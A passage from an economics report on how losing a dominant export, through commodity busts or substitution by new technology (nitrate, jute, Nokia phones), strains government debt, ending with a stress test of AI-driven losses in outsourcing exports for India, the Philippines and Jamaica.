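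Drechsel and Tenreyro (2017), in *Commodity Booms and Busts in Emerging Economies*, fitted a model to Argentina in which a fall in commodity prices cuts export income and raises the interest premium on foreign loans. They estimated that a price 10 percent below its long-run average adds almost 2 percentage points to the premium. Commodity price shocks explained about 38 percent of the swings in Argentina's output growth since 1950 and 61 percent of those in investment growth. Lasting changes in productivity growth mattered less than temporary ones, contrary to what Aguiar and Gopinath's work on default would suggest. Drechsel, McLeay and Tenreyro, in *Monetary Policy for Commodity Booms and Busts*, describe a strong link between commodity prices and borrowing terms in commodity exporters generally. The size of the Argentine effect is unlikely to hold elsewhere, though, because Argentina has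 defaulted repeatedly and its lenders had unusual reasons to worry about its export income.

*Global Cycles* (Reinhart, Reinhart and Trebesch, 2016) identifies 14 booms in international lending since 1815 and compares them with the years in which governments defaulted on foreign creditors. Eleven of the booms ended in a sharp increase in defaults. The six largest default waves all followed the end of a lending boom, and four of them came during a "double bust", in which commodity prices also fell. The share of governments in default rose by an average of 12 percentage points after lending booms and 24 points after double busts.

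Six waves are too few to show that falling commodity prices doubled the damage, especially since lending and commodity prices often fall for the same reason. High American interest rates in the early 1980s, for instance, drew money out of Latin America and also weakened world demand. The double bust that began after 2011 did less harm than the averages would suggest. By 2015 the share of governments in default had risen only from 3 to 6 percent, although commodity prices had fallen about as much as in a typical bust. Some of the damage came later, with Mozambique and Venezuela defaulting in 2017.

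### The oil price fall of 2014–16

Brent crude fell from about $112 a barrel in June 2014 to about $31 in January 2016. American shale companies had added a lot of supply, and in November 2014 the exporters' group OPEC decided not to cut production. Colombia and Nigeria both depended on oil exports but responded in opposite ways.

Colombia let the peso float and kept its reserves. It also had an unused IMF credit line of about $6 billion. Nigeria's central bank devalued the naira in November 2014 and February 2015, then held it near 197 per dollar for 16 months. In June 2015 it stopped supplying dollars to importers of 41 categories of goods, including rice and toothpicks, to save its dollars. The figures below are rounded, and the spreads are approximate.

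| | Colombia | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Oil's share of goods exports before the fall | just over half | more than 90% |
| Currency per dollar, mid-2014 | 1,880 pesos | 155 naira |
| Currency per dollar, February 2016 | 3,435 pesos | 197 naira (more than 300 on the street) |
| Currency per dollar, end of 2016 | 3,000 pesos | 305 naira (about 490 on the street) |
| Foreign exchange reserves, mid-2014 | $46 billion | $37 billion |
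| Foreign exchange reserves, mid-2016 | $47 billion | $26 billion |
| Sovereign spread, mid-2014 to early 2016 | 1.5 to 4 points | 3 to 7 points |
| GDP growth in 2014, 2015 and 2016 | 4.5%, 3.0%, 2.1% | 6.3%, 2.7%, −1.6% |
| Highest inflation rate | 9% | 19% |
| S&P rating, mid-2014 to end of 2016 | BBB throughout | BB− to B |

The peso lost 45 percent of its dollar value, but Colombia's other exports did not make up for the lost oil income. Goods exports other than oil fell from about $26 billion in 2014 to $21 billion in 2016, partly because coal also became cheaper. The country narrowed the gap by reducing its import bill from $64 billion to $45 billion. The current account deficit fell from more than 6 percent of GDP in 2015 to a little over 4 percent in 2016.

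Depreciation also raised Colombia's debt. General government debt increased from about 43 to about 50 percent of GDP in 2015, while the dollar rose 32 percent against the peso. If roughly 30 percent of the debt was in foreign currency, then by the debt equation the exchange rate accounted for 4.1 points of the 7-point increase (43 × 0.30 × 0.32). Colombia nonetheless kept its investment-grade rating, and S&P did not downgrade it until December 2017.

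Nigeria had little reason to fear this effect. Its government owed only about $10 billion abroad, around 2 percent of GDP, and a weaker naira would have raised the naira value of its oil revenue. The overvalued official rate left factories without imported parts and encouraged people with dollars to keep them out of the banks. In 2015 JPMorgan removed Nigeria from its index of emerging countries' local-currency bonds because foreign investors could not trade naira freely, which led many funds to sell. In 2016 the country had its first recession in 25 years, and interest took up about two-thirds of federal government revenue. The central bank gave up the fixed rate in June 2016 and opened a window in April 2017 where investors could trade naira at market rates. Higher oil prices helped reserves recover to about $39 billion by the end of that year.

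Neither Nigeria nor Colombia defaulted on its bonds. Nigeria also had problems besides its peg. It depended more on oil than Colombia did, and in 2016 militants attacked pipelines in the Niger Delta, which reduced how much oil it could export. The contrast fits Broda's finding that pegs make these shocks worse, but two countries are too few to measure by how much.

Colombia's experience also suggests how much the Argentine estimate overstates the rise in borrowing costs. Oil made up half of Colombia's exports, and the price of oil fell by 72 percent, which alone lowered export prices by about 36 percent. By the Argentine estimate, the spread should have risen by about 7 percentage points, but it rose by 2.5.

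### How a lost service export differs

Oil prices can recover because low prices reduce supply. After 2014, companies stopped drilling expensive wells, and in November 2016 OPEC agreed to cut production. Recovery can still come too late for a government, since Brent did not average $100 for a year again until 2022. Service exporters have no such mechanism, because AI does not become more expensive when a call centre closes. Exports displaced by an invention are a closer comparison for them than oil.

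An oil well usually keeps pumping when the price halves, so the country still produces the oil but earns less from it. But when a client cancels a support contract, the agents stop working and GDP falls immediately.

If exports are 20 percent of GDP, a 10 percent fall in their price cuts purchasing power by 2 percent of GDP. In the median country of Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe's sample, GDP then falls by 0.36 percent, or about 0.2 percent for each 1 percent of GDP in lost income. The example country lost $7.5 billion of income at home, or 1.5 percent of GDP, and its economy shrank by 2.5 percent, or about 1.7 percent for each 1 percent lost. Part of that gap arises because the example leaves out the help a weaker currency would give. Even so, estimates based on price shocks are likely to be far too low for the output lost when service contracts disappear.

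Oil money goes mainly to governments and a few companies, so a price fall damages the budget quickly. Colombia's central government collected about 3 percent of GDP from oil in 2013 and almost nothing in 2016. Outsourcing income goes largely to staff, whose wages governments tax lightly, and the example government loses only about 0.4 percent of GDP in revenue. Households bear more of the loss and may fall behind on mortgages and car loans, which could weaken local banks. Depreciation also helps a government that exports oil much more than one whose citizens sell office work, because the oil exporter earns dollars itself and each dollar becomes worth more in local money.

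The Colombian peso fell along with the price of oil, which traders could follow all day. Office work has no quoted price, so investors have to guess from share prices, company announcements and trade figures that arrive months late. A service exporter's currency could therefore fall too early or too late. The volatility measure that Hilscher and Nosbusch used would not capture the shock if clients cancelled contracts while fees stayed the same.

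### Estimates that still apply

The evidence on exchange rates is the most useful, once the elasticity is converted into lost income. Australian exports averaged roughly 18 percent of GDP in the period Chen and Rogoff studied, and commodities made up 60 percent of them. A 10 percent fall in commodity prices therefore cost Australia about 1.1 percent of GDP and was associated with a real depreciation of 3.9 to 8.1 percent. At the same ratio, the example country's net loss of 1.2 percent of GDP would lead to a depreciation of 4 to 9 percent. The trade formula gave 6 percent, which is within that range. This agreement is reassuring because the two methods share no data, although Australia is a rich country with well-developed financial markets. Because commodity price falls are partly temporary, a permanent loss should move a currency further. However, Cashin and colleagues found no long-run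 link in most of the countries they studied, so a service exporter's currency might hardly respond for years.

Broda's result probably applies to service exporters in direction but not in size. A floating currency should still help them, because imports can adjust as Colombia's did. But it will help less if the lost work does not come back at any plausible wage and the country has few other exports to expand.

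Colombia provides a rough guide to how much borrowing costs might rise. Its oil exports fell by about $18 billion between 2014 and 2016, or nearly 5 percent of its 2014 GDP, and its spread rose by as much as 2.5 percentage points. That is about half a point for each 1 percent of GDP in lost exports. At that rate, the example country's loss would add about 0.6 points, close to the half-point rise assumed in the debt calculation. Oil did not cause all of Colombia's increase, because spreads were rising throughout the emerging world in early 2016. But lenders also expected oil to recover somewhat, and they would charge more if they believed the loss of income was permanent.

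The default waves that Reinhart and colleagues describe are a poor guide to AI's effects worldwide. A commodity bust hits dozens of exporters at once, whereas only a few countries depend on outsourced services, and most others would gain from cheaper software. In those few countries, however, AI could cause both a loss of exports and an outflow of capital. If investors sold Indian shares because they expected AI to replace programmers, India would lose foreign investment just when it needed money to cover the fall in exports.

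## When a new technology replaced a country's main export

Cutting prices seldom wins back customers who have switched to a cheaper substitute. After German companies developed a commercial synthetic indigo in 1897, Indian planters slashed the price of their natural dye without success, according to Macmillan's *Global Trade*. By 1914, natural indigo made up only about 4 percent of world use, according to MAP Academy. India was a British colony, so its case does not show how such a loss affects a sovereign borrower. The governments of Chile, Bangladesh and Finland had to pay their own debts while a new technology took away their country's main export.

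### Chilean nitrate

Chile won the world's main deposits of sodium nitrate, in the Atacama Desert, in a war with Peru and Bolivia that ended in 1883. Sodium nitrate was used as a fertilizer and to make explosives. At its peak, it earned more than three-quarters of Chile's export income and over half of its government's revenue, according to *From Boom to Bust* (Rodríguez-Morales, 2026).

In 1913 German factories began using the chemist Fritz Haber's process to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, which they could turn into fertilizer or explosives. Germany bought about a third of Chile's nitrate that year. According to 1914-1918-online's *Nitrate Production in Latin America*, it bought none from 1915 to 1918, when the war cut off its supplies. It made its own instead. Chilean nitrate's share of world fertilizer output fell from 54.7 percent in 1913 to 23.9 percent in 1922, according to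 *El fin del ciclo de expansión del salitre en Chile* (González Miranda, Calderón Gajardo and Artaza Barrios, 2016).

Historians disagree about when the crisis in Chile's nitrate industry began. González Miranda and colleagues choose 1919, when exports dropped from 2.9 million tonnes to 0.9 million. Rodríguez-Morales tests two later dates: 1928, when Germany began selling a perfect synthetic substitute, and 1931, when exports of the natural product practically stopped. Export volumes support the later dates, because they were back to 2.9 million tonnes in 1929, close to the wartime record. The world was using so much more fertilizer that Chile could lose a large share of the market and still sell as much as before. But the price had already fallen, from more than $86 a tonne in 1920 to no more than $50 from 1922 onward.

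The government's income from nitrate became erratic. Album Desierto's *Exports of Nitrate and their percentage of Contribution to the Ordinary Income* reproduces figures from the producers' association showing that nitrate's share of ordinary revenue fell from 50 percent in 1920 to 24 percent in 1929. The share fell because the government's other revenue tripled. Nitrate revenue was nearly the same in both years, at 317 million and 300 million pesos, but it dropped to 118 million in 1922 and 175 million in 1926.

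From 1910 onward, Alejandro Bertrand, an expert on the fertilizer trade, warned Chileans about the threat. An anonymous book mocked his forecasts in 1918, and a government commission that toured the nitrate provinces in 1919 expected a short crisis. In 1921 Bertrand complained that people called every slump temporary.

In 1930 Chile's nitrate producers were hopeful again because the Guggenheims, an American mining family, had a new process that could use much poorer ore and cut labour costs by 75 percent, according to Time's *Business & Finance*. The government merged the producers into one company and took half the shares. In exchange for dividends, it gave up an export tax that had raised $30 million the year before. The company later paid the government in bonds, which the government sold to the central bank to raise money, according to Riveros (2009), in *La Gran Depresión (1929-1932)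 en Chile*. Nitrate exports fell from 2.9 million tonnes in 1929 to 243,000 in 1932.

### Nitrate, the Depression and the foreign loans

Chile stopped paying its foreign debt in July 1931. The Great Depression was ruining exporters everywhere at the time, so the loss of nitrate exports may not have been the cause. Of the 20 Latin American countries in the tables of Marichal's *A Century of Debt Crises in Latin America*, 14 suspended some or all of their payments between 1931 and 1934. Bolivia and Peru, which no longer had nitrate to sell, suspended payments before Chile did.

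*Foreign Debt Policies in South America, 1929-1945* (Abreu, 2000) compares Chile with Argentina and Brazil, which helps separate the causes of the fall in Chile's exports. The terms of trade fell by 45 to 50 percent in all three countries. Export volume fell by 70 percent in Chile but only 15 percent in Argentina, and it rose in Brazil. Chile's export income therefore fell by 83 percent, from £57 million in 1929 to £9.9 million in 1932. Nitrate accounts for much of the lost volume. But copper exports also fell, to about a third of their 1929 level, although no invention had replaced copper.

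Chile had also borrowed heavily. After the slump of 1919–22, governments borrowed abroad for public works, partly to create jobs for the unemployed. The national government's debt rose from $152 million in 1925 to $334 million in 1930, according to Jorgensen and Sachs's *Default and Renegotiation of Latin American Foreign Bonds in the Interwar Period* (1988). Of the $229 million the government raised in foreign bonds in the 1920s, $177 million was for public works and the rest was for refinancing older loans, according to Marichal. But export income was slightly lower in 1929 than in 1920. American lending to Latin America peaked in 1927–28 and had stopped by 1931. By then debt payments were taking a quarter of Chile's export income, according to Abreu. Riveros puts the share at almost half in 1930.

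A rough calculation separates the effects of the lost nitrate income and the loans. Nitrate made up about half of Chile's exports by the late 1920s, so the country's other exports must have lost about 69 percent of their value by 1932. If nitrate income had also fallen by only 69 percent, Chile would have earned about £17.5 million. If the government had not added to its debt after 1925, it would have owed about £42 million instead of £92 million.

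| Debt as a multiple of 1932 exports | Actual exports (£9.9 million) | Exports if nitrate had fallen only as much as the rest (£17.5 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual debt (£92 million) | 9.3 | 5.3 |
| Debt at its 1925 level (£42 million) | 4.2 | 2.4 |

Argentina's debt never went much above twice its exports, and its national government kept paying. Brazil's reached 5.5 times, and from late 1931 it paid most of its interest in new bonds instead of cash. Even if nitrate had done no worse than copper, Chile would have been about as badly placed as Brazil, so it would probably have missed some payments anyway. Its position would have been close to Argentina's only if it had avoided both the loans and the extra fall in nitrate. Chile borrowed partly because nitrate was already failing, so the two causes are linked. Abreu gives an even higher ratio of 11.5 for 1932, probably because the pound's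 fall had raised the sterling cost of the half of the debt that was in dollars.

Chile kept the peso fixed to gold until April 1932, seven months after Britain had left the gold standard. To do this, it let the money in circulation fall by more than 30 percent between 1929 and 1931. Riveros argues that an earlier devaluation would have allowed a faster recovery. After the government ended the fixed rate, the peso lost two-thirds of its value against the pound within the year. If Chile had still been paying its debts, their cost in pesos would have tripled.

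No new export replaced nitrate in the 1930s. The volume of imports in 1932 was about 80 percent below its 1929 level. Existing industries in Santiago and Valparaíso, such as textiles, chemicals and metalworking, expanded, probably in part to replace goods that Chileans could no longer afford to import. Rodríguez-Morales used synthetic control to compare these two provinces with a weighted mix of other provinces that had developed similarly before the crash. Industrial production, wages and assets in the two provinces rose to roughly 3 to 7 times the levels estimated from that mix. The nitrate provinces had no such growth, although copper mining probably took on some of their workers. The estimates include the effect of tariffs and scarce imports, which would have helped factories near the capital even if nitrate had survived. Chile's total output did not return to its 1929 level until about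 1940.

In 1935 a law tied Chile's debt payments to the profits of the nitrate sales corporation and to taxes on foreign copper companies. Chile used half the money to buy back bonds at their market price, far below face value. Its outstanding dollar bonds fell from $264 million in 1930 to $140 million in 1945. Jorgensen and Sachs found that Argentina, which repaid much more of what it had borrowed, got no easier access to credit after the war.

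### Bangladeshi jute

Jute, a plant fibre that mills spin into sacks and carpet backing, earned about 90 percent of Bangladesh's export income just after independence in 1971. It competed with polypropylene, a plastic made from oil and gas. *The World Jute Market*, a World Bank study from the 1970s, compared the American prices of jute and polypropylene carpet backing from 1966 to 1972. Jute lost much of its share of its main traditional markets over three decades (Boyce 1995), but it remained Bangladesh's largest source of foreign currency until the mid-1980s (Kabir and Salema, *An Analysis of the Potential of Jute Exports from Bangladesh*).

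Bangladesh's government had nationalized most of the jute mills in 1972, and they usually lost money. Jute cost the budget more than it brought in, so losing the export did little damage to public revenue. A restructuring programme that the World Bank promoted from 1993 sped up privatization. By 2007, 111 of the remaining 129 mills were in private hands, according to *Flip flopping fibres* in The Financial Express.

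Polypropylene never replaced jute completely. The same article says Bangladesh's share of the global jute market has fallen from 80 percent to under 20 percent, but the Bangladesh Enterprise Institute's *Reviving Exports of Jute Products from Bangladesh* puts its share of world jute exports at 63 percent in 2018. Both figures may be right, because India grows a lot of jute and uses most of it at home. Bangladesh's jute exports earned about $500 million in 1980–81, or about $1.7 billion at today's prices. They have earned around $1 billion a year for more than a decade, according to *Bangladesh's Jute Industry Loses Global Edge to High Costs, Outdated Tech* (2026). After inflation, they have fallen by about 40 percent in 45 years.

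Garments replaced jute as Bangladesh's main export, partly through luck. Rich countries limited how much clothing they would import from each country, and companies in South Korea and Hong Kong that had used up their quotas looked for countries with unused quotas. In 1979 the Korean conglomerate Daewoo began training 130 employees of Desh, a Bangladeshi garment company, and many of them later started their own factories. Garments grew from 0.3 percent of exports in 1980 to about half in 1990–91, overtaking jute in 1987–88, and reached 87 percent in 2018.

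Garments took longer to replace the foreign currency Bangladesh earned from jute than to match jute's export revenue, because the garment factories bought their cloth abroad. In 1990–91 garments earned $867 million and jute about $400 million. If imported cloth, buttons and zips took 70 percent of garment revenue, Bangladesh kept only about $260 million of it, less than it earned from jute. After subtracting these imports, garment earnings passed jute earnings a couple of years later, more than ten years after Desh's first shipments.

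Foreign donors covered much of the gap. In most years of the 1980s, Bangladesh received more money from aid than from exports, partly as grants and partly as loans, typically at around 1 percent interest over 30 or 40 years. Bangladeshis working abroad, mostly in the Gulf, sent home another $400 million to $800 million a year. The taka lost more than half its value against the dollar during the decade, in small steps, and the government did not default. But Bangladesh now depends on garments almost as heavily as it once did on jute. *Is the Bangladesh Paradox Sustainable?* (2024) concludes that the industry's dominance holds back other manufacturing exports.

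### Finland after Nokia

Nokia was the world's largest maker of mobile phones when Apple released the iPhone in 2007. By 2013, iPhones and phones running Google's Android software had taken nearly all of Nokia's smartphone customers, and Nokia agreed that year to sell its phone business to Microsoft.

Nokia accounted for about 4 percent of the Finnish economy in 2000, according to the World Economic Forum's *What's happening to Finland's economy?* (2015), and for a quarter of Finland's economic growth from 1998 to 2007, according to ETLA (2012), a Finnish research institute. Its share of Finnish exports peaked at 20 percent, according to Dyrehaugen's *Finland*. The only figure for tax, 23 percent of corporate tax revenue, comes from a personal blog, *The Nokia Phase Transition*. Even if that is right, Nokia would have paid only about 3 percent of all Finnish taxes, because corporate tax was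 about an eighth of the total.

Finland's exports of electrical and electronic goods fell by half and did not recover. Bank of Finland Bulletin's *A brief history of Finnish foreign trade* attributes this to the phone business rather than the financial crisis of the same years. Dyrehaugen writes that Finland's total exports fell by half, but only its electrical and electronic exports did. The current account went from a peak surplus of nearly 7 percent of GDP to a deficit of €1.3 billion, or 0.7 percent of GDP, in 2011, according to Fox Business' *Nokia's Woes Cast Doubt Over Finnish Welfare Model*. Phones were only part of the reason for the deficit, as Finnish companies were also moving paper mills to Asia and Latin America, and energy made up a fifth of imports in a year when oil was expensive.

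In the early 1990s, after Finland's trade with the Soviet Union collapsed, the markka lost roughly a third of its value, which helped exporters, including Nokia. Finland had used the euro since 1999, so it had no currency of its own to devalue after the iPhone appeared in 2007. Finnish labour could become cheaper only if hourly pay rose more slowly than elsewhere. In 2016 unions and employers agreed that people would work 24 more hours a year for the same pay, which lowered hourly labour costs by only about 1.4 percent.

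Finland's economy shrank in 2012, 2013 and 2014, and government debt rose from about 33 percent of GDP in 2008 to about 60 percent in 2014. Standard & Poor's lowered the country's rating from AAA to AA+ in October 2014, but the government could still borrow for ten years at about 1 percent, only some 0.2 percentage points more than Germany. The damage to the public finances was slow. In December 2025 ETLA still described the budget deficits as chronic, and debt by then was more than 80 percent of GDP.

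### Why only Chile defaulted

| | Chile | Bangladesh | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export and its substitute | Nitrate; synthetic fertilizer | Jute; polypropylene | Nokia phones; iPhone and Android |
| Share of exports at its height | More than three-quarters | About 90% | About 20% |
| Share of public revenue | Over half at the peak, 24% in 1929 | Little or none, after the mills' losses | Perhaps 3% of taxes |
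| Spread of the substitute | 15 to 18 years from the first factories | About three decades | About six years |
| Loss of sales | Tonnage down 92%, 1929–32 | Earnings down about 40% after inflation since 1980–81 | Electronics exports halved |
| Current account | Import volume cut by 80% | Large deficits, which aid and soft loans covered | From a surplus of nearly 7% of GDP to a small deficit |
| Exchange rate | Fixed to gold until 1932, then lost two-thirds | Lost more than half in the 1980s, gradually | Euro |
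| Government debt | Bonds in pounds and dollars | Long, cheap loans in foreign currency | Bonds in euros, at about 1% in 2014 |
| What replaced the income | Factories for the home market; copper later | Garments | No single product |
| Outcome | Default in 1931 | No default | Lower rating, no debt crisis |

A slow loss gives a country time to adjust, and Bangladesh had about three decades. Finland had only six years, but the business it lost made up at most a fifth of its exports. Chile had longer than Finland to anticipate the substitute for its main export, but then lost 83 percent of its export income in three years, a fall that neither the technology nor the Depression would have caused alone.

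All three governments borrowed while they adjusted, and the terms mattered more than the borrowing itself. Chile needed new loans from New York every year to keep its public works going, and it had no other lender when those loans stopped. Aid donors kept lending to Bangladesh for reasons that had little to do with its exports. Finland's creditors accepted 1 percent interest because its debt had been low to begin with and the euro area's central bank backed the bond market.

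Chile's debts were in pounds and dollars, so the government had to find foreign currency that its exporters no longer earned. Bangladesh also owed foreign currency, and its exchange rate fell sharply, but the yearly payments were too small to cause a default. Finland collected its taxes and paid its debts in euros, so it did not face this problem, but it recovered slowly without the help of a cheaper currency. Debt in foreign currency therefore seems dangerous mainly when the loans are also expensive or short-term.

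Bangladesh's garment industry did not grow out of its jute mills, and the foreign partners and quotas came from outside the jute industry. Rodríguez-Morales found something similar within Chile, where managers, traders and capital in Santiago moved into manufacturing, while miners in the north had few other jobs to go to and their equipment had few other uses. A second export gives a country little protection if it falls in the same slump. Chile already exported copper, but copper's price and sales collapsed at the same time as nitrate's.

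Three countries cannot show which of these differences was decisive. The world economy was also collapsing in Chile's case and not in the others.

### An export that survived its substitute

Historians write about nitrate, jute and Nokia's phones because they declined. The three cases can show what happens to a government after it loses an important export, but not how often a new technology causes such a loss. Estimating that frequency would require a list of all the exports that people once expected an invention to replace, including those that survived.

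Natural rubber survived competition from synthetic rubber. When Japan seized the plantations of Southeast Asia in 1942, the United States built a large synthetic rubber industry within a few years. Rubber earned more than half of Malaya's export income in the 1950s, and planters and officials there feared that synthetic rubber would ruin them. By the late 1970s natural rubber had fallen to about 30 percent of world rubber consumption. Its share then recovered to nearly half because car makers switched to radial tyres, which need more natural rubber. World production of natural rubber has grown from about 1.9 million tonnes in 1950 to around 14 million today. Malayan growers also cut their costs by replanting with trees that yielded much more latex, and they survived at lower prices after inflation.

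After a substitute appears, sales of an export that will collapse can look similar for years to sales of one that will survive. Chilean nitrate in the 1920s and natural rubber in the 1960s were both losing market share, but both sold near-record tonnages because demand was growing fast. Synthetic nitrate was chemically the same as natural nitrate, so farmers had no reason to pay more for Chile's. But synthetic rubber could not match the strength and heat resistance of natural rubber in heavy tyres, so tyre makers kept buying both.

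## What the chain implies for India, the Philippines and smaller exporters

Nobody can yet tell whether Indian software and Philippine call centres will collapse as nitrate did or survive as natural rubber did. The stress test below therefore calculates the damage from four outcomes without estimating how likely any of them is. The arithmetic is original to this report, not a published forecast. The test applies the formulas for the net foreign-exchange loss, the exchange rate and government debt to three countries over five years, assuming that their exposed service exports keep growing at their recent rate, stop growing, fall by 25 percent or fall by 60 percent.

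India's total service exports are still growing. In July 2026 they were $38.25 billion, 13.4 percent higher than a year earlier, according to webindia123's *India's services exports rise 13.4% to USD 38.25 billion in July* (2026).

### Inputs

The third country is Jamaica, whose call centres work mostly for American companies. Its figures are round approximations and assumptions for the period before Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025, so its results are much rougher than the others.

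| | India | Philippines | Jamaica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed service exports | $221.4 billion | $33.5 billion | $1 billion |
| GDP | $3,950 billion | $494 billion | $20 billion |
| Exposed exports as a share of GDP | 5.6% | 6.8% | 5% |
| Recent growth of exposed exports, per year | 7.7% | 5% | 5% |
| Imported inputs and foreign owners' profits, share of these exports | 14% | 25% | 35% |
| Share of lost income that would have gone on imports | 25% | 25% | 40% |
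| Current account response to a 1% real depreciation, points of GDP | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Foreign exchange reserves | $699.4 billion | $98.0 billion | $6 billion |
| Government debt in five years if exports keep growing | 79% of GDP | 58% of GDP | 65% of GDP |
| Foreign-currency share of that debt | 5% | 32% | 60% |
| Government revenue | 20.2% of GDP | 16.7% of GDP | 30% of GDP |
| Share of debt refinanced each year | 1/13 | 1/7 | 1/8 |

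India's export growth is the average from the Reserve Bank's last two annual surveys. Mishra puts India's services surplus at $217 billion, a record 5.5 percent of GDP, which implies the GDP figure in the table. The response of 0.18 is the IMF's estimate for India in its 2026 review of external positions. That is 50 percent higher than the 0.12 from the older trade formula, so the table raises that formula's results for the Philippines and Jamaica by 50 percent.

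India's debt figure is Fitch's forecast, and the Philippine figure assumes debt stays at the peak Moody's expects. The revenue figure comes from the IMF's yearly review of the Indian economy, *India 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025). The review projected lower debt than Fitch, 76.9 percent of GDP in 2030–31, but that projection predates the rise in oil prices.

### Two ways to measure a loss

A country whose exports stop growing earns as many dollars from them as before, but its fuel imports and foreign debt payments keep rising. The table therefore compares exports after five years with today's level and with the level they would have reached if growth had continued.

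| Path | India, compared with today | India, compared with continued growth | Philippines and Jamaica, compared with today | Philippines and Jamaica, compared with continued growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues | +45% | 0 | +28% | 0 |
| Growth stops | 0 | −31% | 0 | −22% |
| 25% fall | −25% | −48% | −25% | −41% |
| 60% fall | −60% | −72% | −60% | −69% |

For India, five years without export growth would leave a larger gap from the previous growth path than losing a quarter of exports overnight. The gap would be larger still if exports have recently grown faster than the Reserve Bank's survey shows. Business Standard reports that Nasscom now puts India's technology exports for 2025–26 at $264.4 billion, up 13 percent from $233.3 billion. If that growth rate is accurate, a halt would leave exports after five years 46 percent below the level they would otherwise have reached.

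### One calculation in full

Five more years of 5 percent growth would raise the Philippines' exposed exports from $33.5 billion to $42.8 billion. If they instead fell by 25 percent, to $25.1 billion, they would be 41 percent lower than with that growth. Assuming GDP and reserves, measured in dollars, would also have grown by 5 percent a year, the shortfall would equal the same share of GDP as losing 41 percent of these exports today, or $13.8 billion.

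net loss = 13.8 × (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.25) + 0.3 = $8.1 billion, or 1.6% of GDP

required real depreciation = 1.64 ÷ 0.21 = 7.8%

fall in GDP = 13.8 × (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.6 = $17.3 billion, or 3.5%

The $0.3 billion represents new payments for foreign AI, set at 1 percent of exposed exports as in the example country. The 0.6 is the share of each lost dollar that would have gone to imports, saving and taxes.

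Four effects then raise government debt to about 64 percent of GDP instead of 58. The weaker peso adds 1.4 percentage points, the smaller economy 2.0 and five years of lost taxes 1.8. Higher interest rates add the other 0.8, with rates rising by half a point for each 1 percent of GDP lost, roughly as Colombia's did after 2014. The calculation probably overstates the rise in debt, because it ignores the jobs that a weaker peso would create in other industries.

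### Results

The last three columns are based on the loss compared with continued growth.

| Path | Net loss compared with today, % of GDP | Net loss compared with continued growth, % of GDP | Yearly loss as a share of reserves | Real depreciation needed | Debt after five years, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **India** | | | | | |
| Growth continues | gain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 79 |
| Growth stops | under 0.1 | 1.2 | 7% | 7% | 83 |
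| 25% fall | 1.0 | 1.8 | 10% | 10% | 85 |
| 60% fall | 2.2 | 2.7 | 15% | 15% | 89 |
| **Philippines** | | | | | |
| Growth continues | gain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| Growth stops | under 0.1 | 0.9 | 5% | 4% | 61 |
| 25% fall | 1.0 | 1.6 | 8% | 8% | 64 |
| 60% fall | 2.4 | 2.7 | 14% | 13% | 68 |
| **Jamaica** | | | | | |
| Growth continues | gain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 65 |
| Growth stops | under 0.1 | 0.5 | 2% | 2% | 67 |
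| 25% fall | 0.5 | 0.9 | 3% | 3% | 69 |
| 60% fall | 1.2 | 1.4 | 5% | 4% | 72 |

India and the Philippines lose almost the same share of GDP. The Philippines depends more on exposed exports, but more of the revenue already goes abroad to pay for imported inputs and foreign owners' profits. India's exports were also growing faster, so India has more growth to lose. Jamaica loses the least foreign currency, partly because its outsourcing industry is smaller relative to its economy and partly because Jamaicans who lose income cut back heavily on imports.

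Even the 60 percent fall does not by itself bankrupt any of the three governments. It raises their debt by 7 to 10 points of GDP over five years, which is serious but close to the 8 points Moody's added to its forecast of Philippine debt between 2024 and 2026.

### Why India could absorb a large loss

India's main protection is that its government borrows mostly at home. The IMF projected that general government would borrow 6.3 percent of GDP in 2025–26, with only 0.1 percent of GDP coming from abroad. A weaker rupee therefore adds little to the debt ratio, while slower growth and lost taxes add more than 5 percentage points because the debt is already large.

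India also started from a small current account deficit. The IMF estimates that it was 0.7 percent of GDP in 2025–26, adjusted for the business cycle, and judges that a country with India's income and growth prospects could reasonably run a deficit of 2.3 percent. That 1.6-point gap would cover the whole loss if growth stopped and most of the loss from a 25 percent fall, provided foreigners were willing to lend or invest more. But the IMF expects a deficit of 2 percent of GDP in 2026–27, which would use up most of this room.

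India's reserves offer less protection than their size suggests. In March 2026 they were 108 percent of what the IMF's formula requires, near the bottom of the range it considers adequate. Covering the loss from a 25 percent fall would cost about $71 billion a year at today's scale and push reserves below that range within a year. Of the $699.4 billion India held in late November, $585.0 billion was in foreign currencies and $91.2 billion in gold, according to Xinhua. The central bank could sell some gold, but it also has to prepare for banks to repay the deposits that its swap facility attracted.

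### Why the Philippines depends on two kinds of labour income

The Philippines pays for its imports largely with earnings from outsourcing and money sent home by workers abroad. In 2025, outsourcing exports and net transfers totaled $66.2 billion, nearly equal to the goods trade deficit of $66.7 billion. India has similar inflows from both sources, but it also earns large sums from engineering, consulting and other services, and its government has very little foreign-currency debt.

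The Philippines would face this loss with its external accounts already under strain. Its balance of payments deficit was $3.14 billion in September 2026, the largest in a month since January 2025 (Ta-Asan, 2026, *BOP deficit swells to $3.14 billion in September*). The deficit from January to October was $10.6 billion, more than the yearly loss from a 25 percent fall in outsourcing. The country could cover either the deficit or the outsourcing loss for a few years, but covering both would cut its reserves by roughly a fifth each year.

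### Why Jamaica could still be the most vulnerable

The formulas leave out the borrower's size, which matters to investors. Rating agencies put Jamaica's debt below investment grade, and its few dollar bonds seldom trade. Fund managers can drop them without much effect on their returns.

According to the table, the Jamaican government owes about $7.8 billion in foreign currency and has to refinance about $1 billion of it each year. That $1 billion is nearly six times the country's net loss from a 25 percent fall in exposed exports. If lenders refused to refinance the debt because they feared for the call centres, Jamaica would lose far more dollars than it would from the call centres' lost sales. Reserves of $6 billion would cover the shortfall for several years, but Jamaica also needs them after hurricanes, when tourists stay away and the island imports building materials.

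Other small exporters may depend more on outsourcing than Jamaica does. If Jamaica's exposed exports were 10 percent of GDP instead of 5, a 25 percent fall in those exports would cost it 1.7 percent of GDP, about as much as it costs India and the Philippines.

### Changing the assumptions

Apart from the fall in exports, the assumptions that matter most are how much imports shrink as people lose income and how strongly trade responds to the exchange rate. The table shows recalculated results for the 25 percent fall in exports, compared with continued growth.

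| | India | Philippines | Jamaica |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original assumptions** | | | |
| Real depreciation needed | 10% | 8% | 3% |
| Points added to the debt ratio | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.3 |
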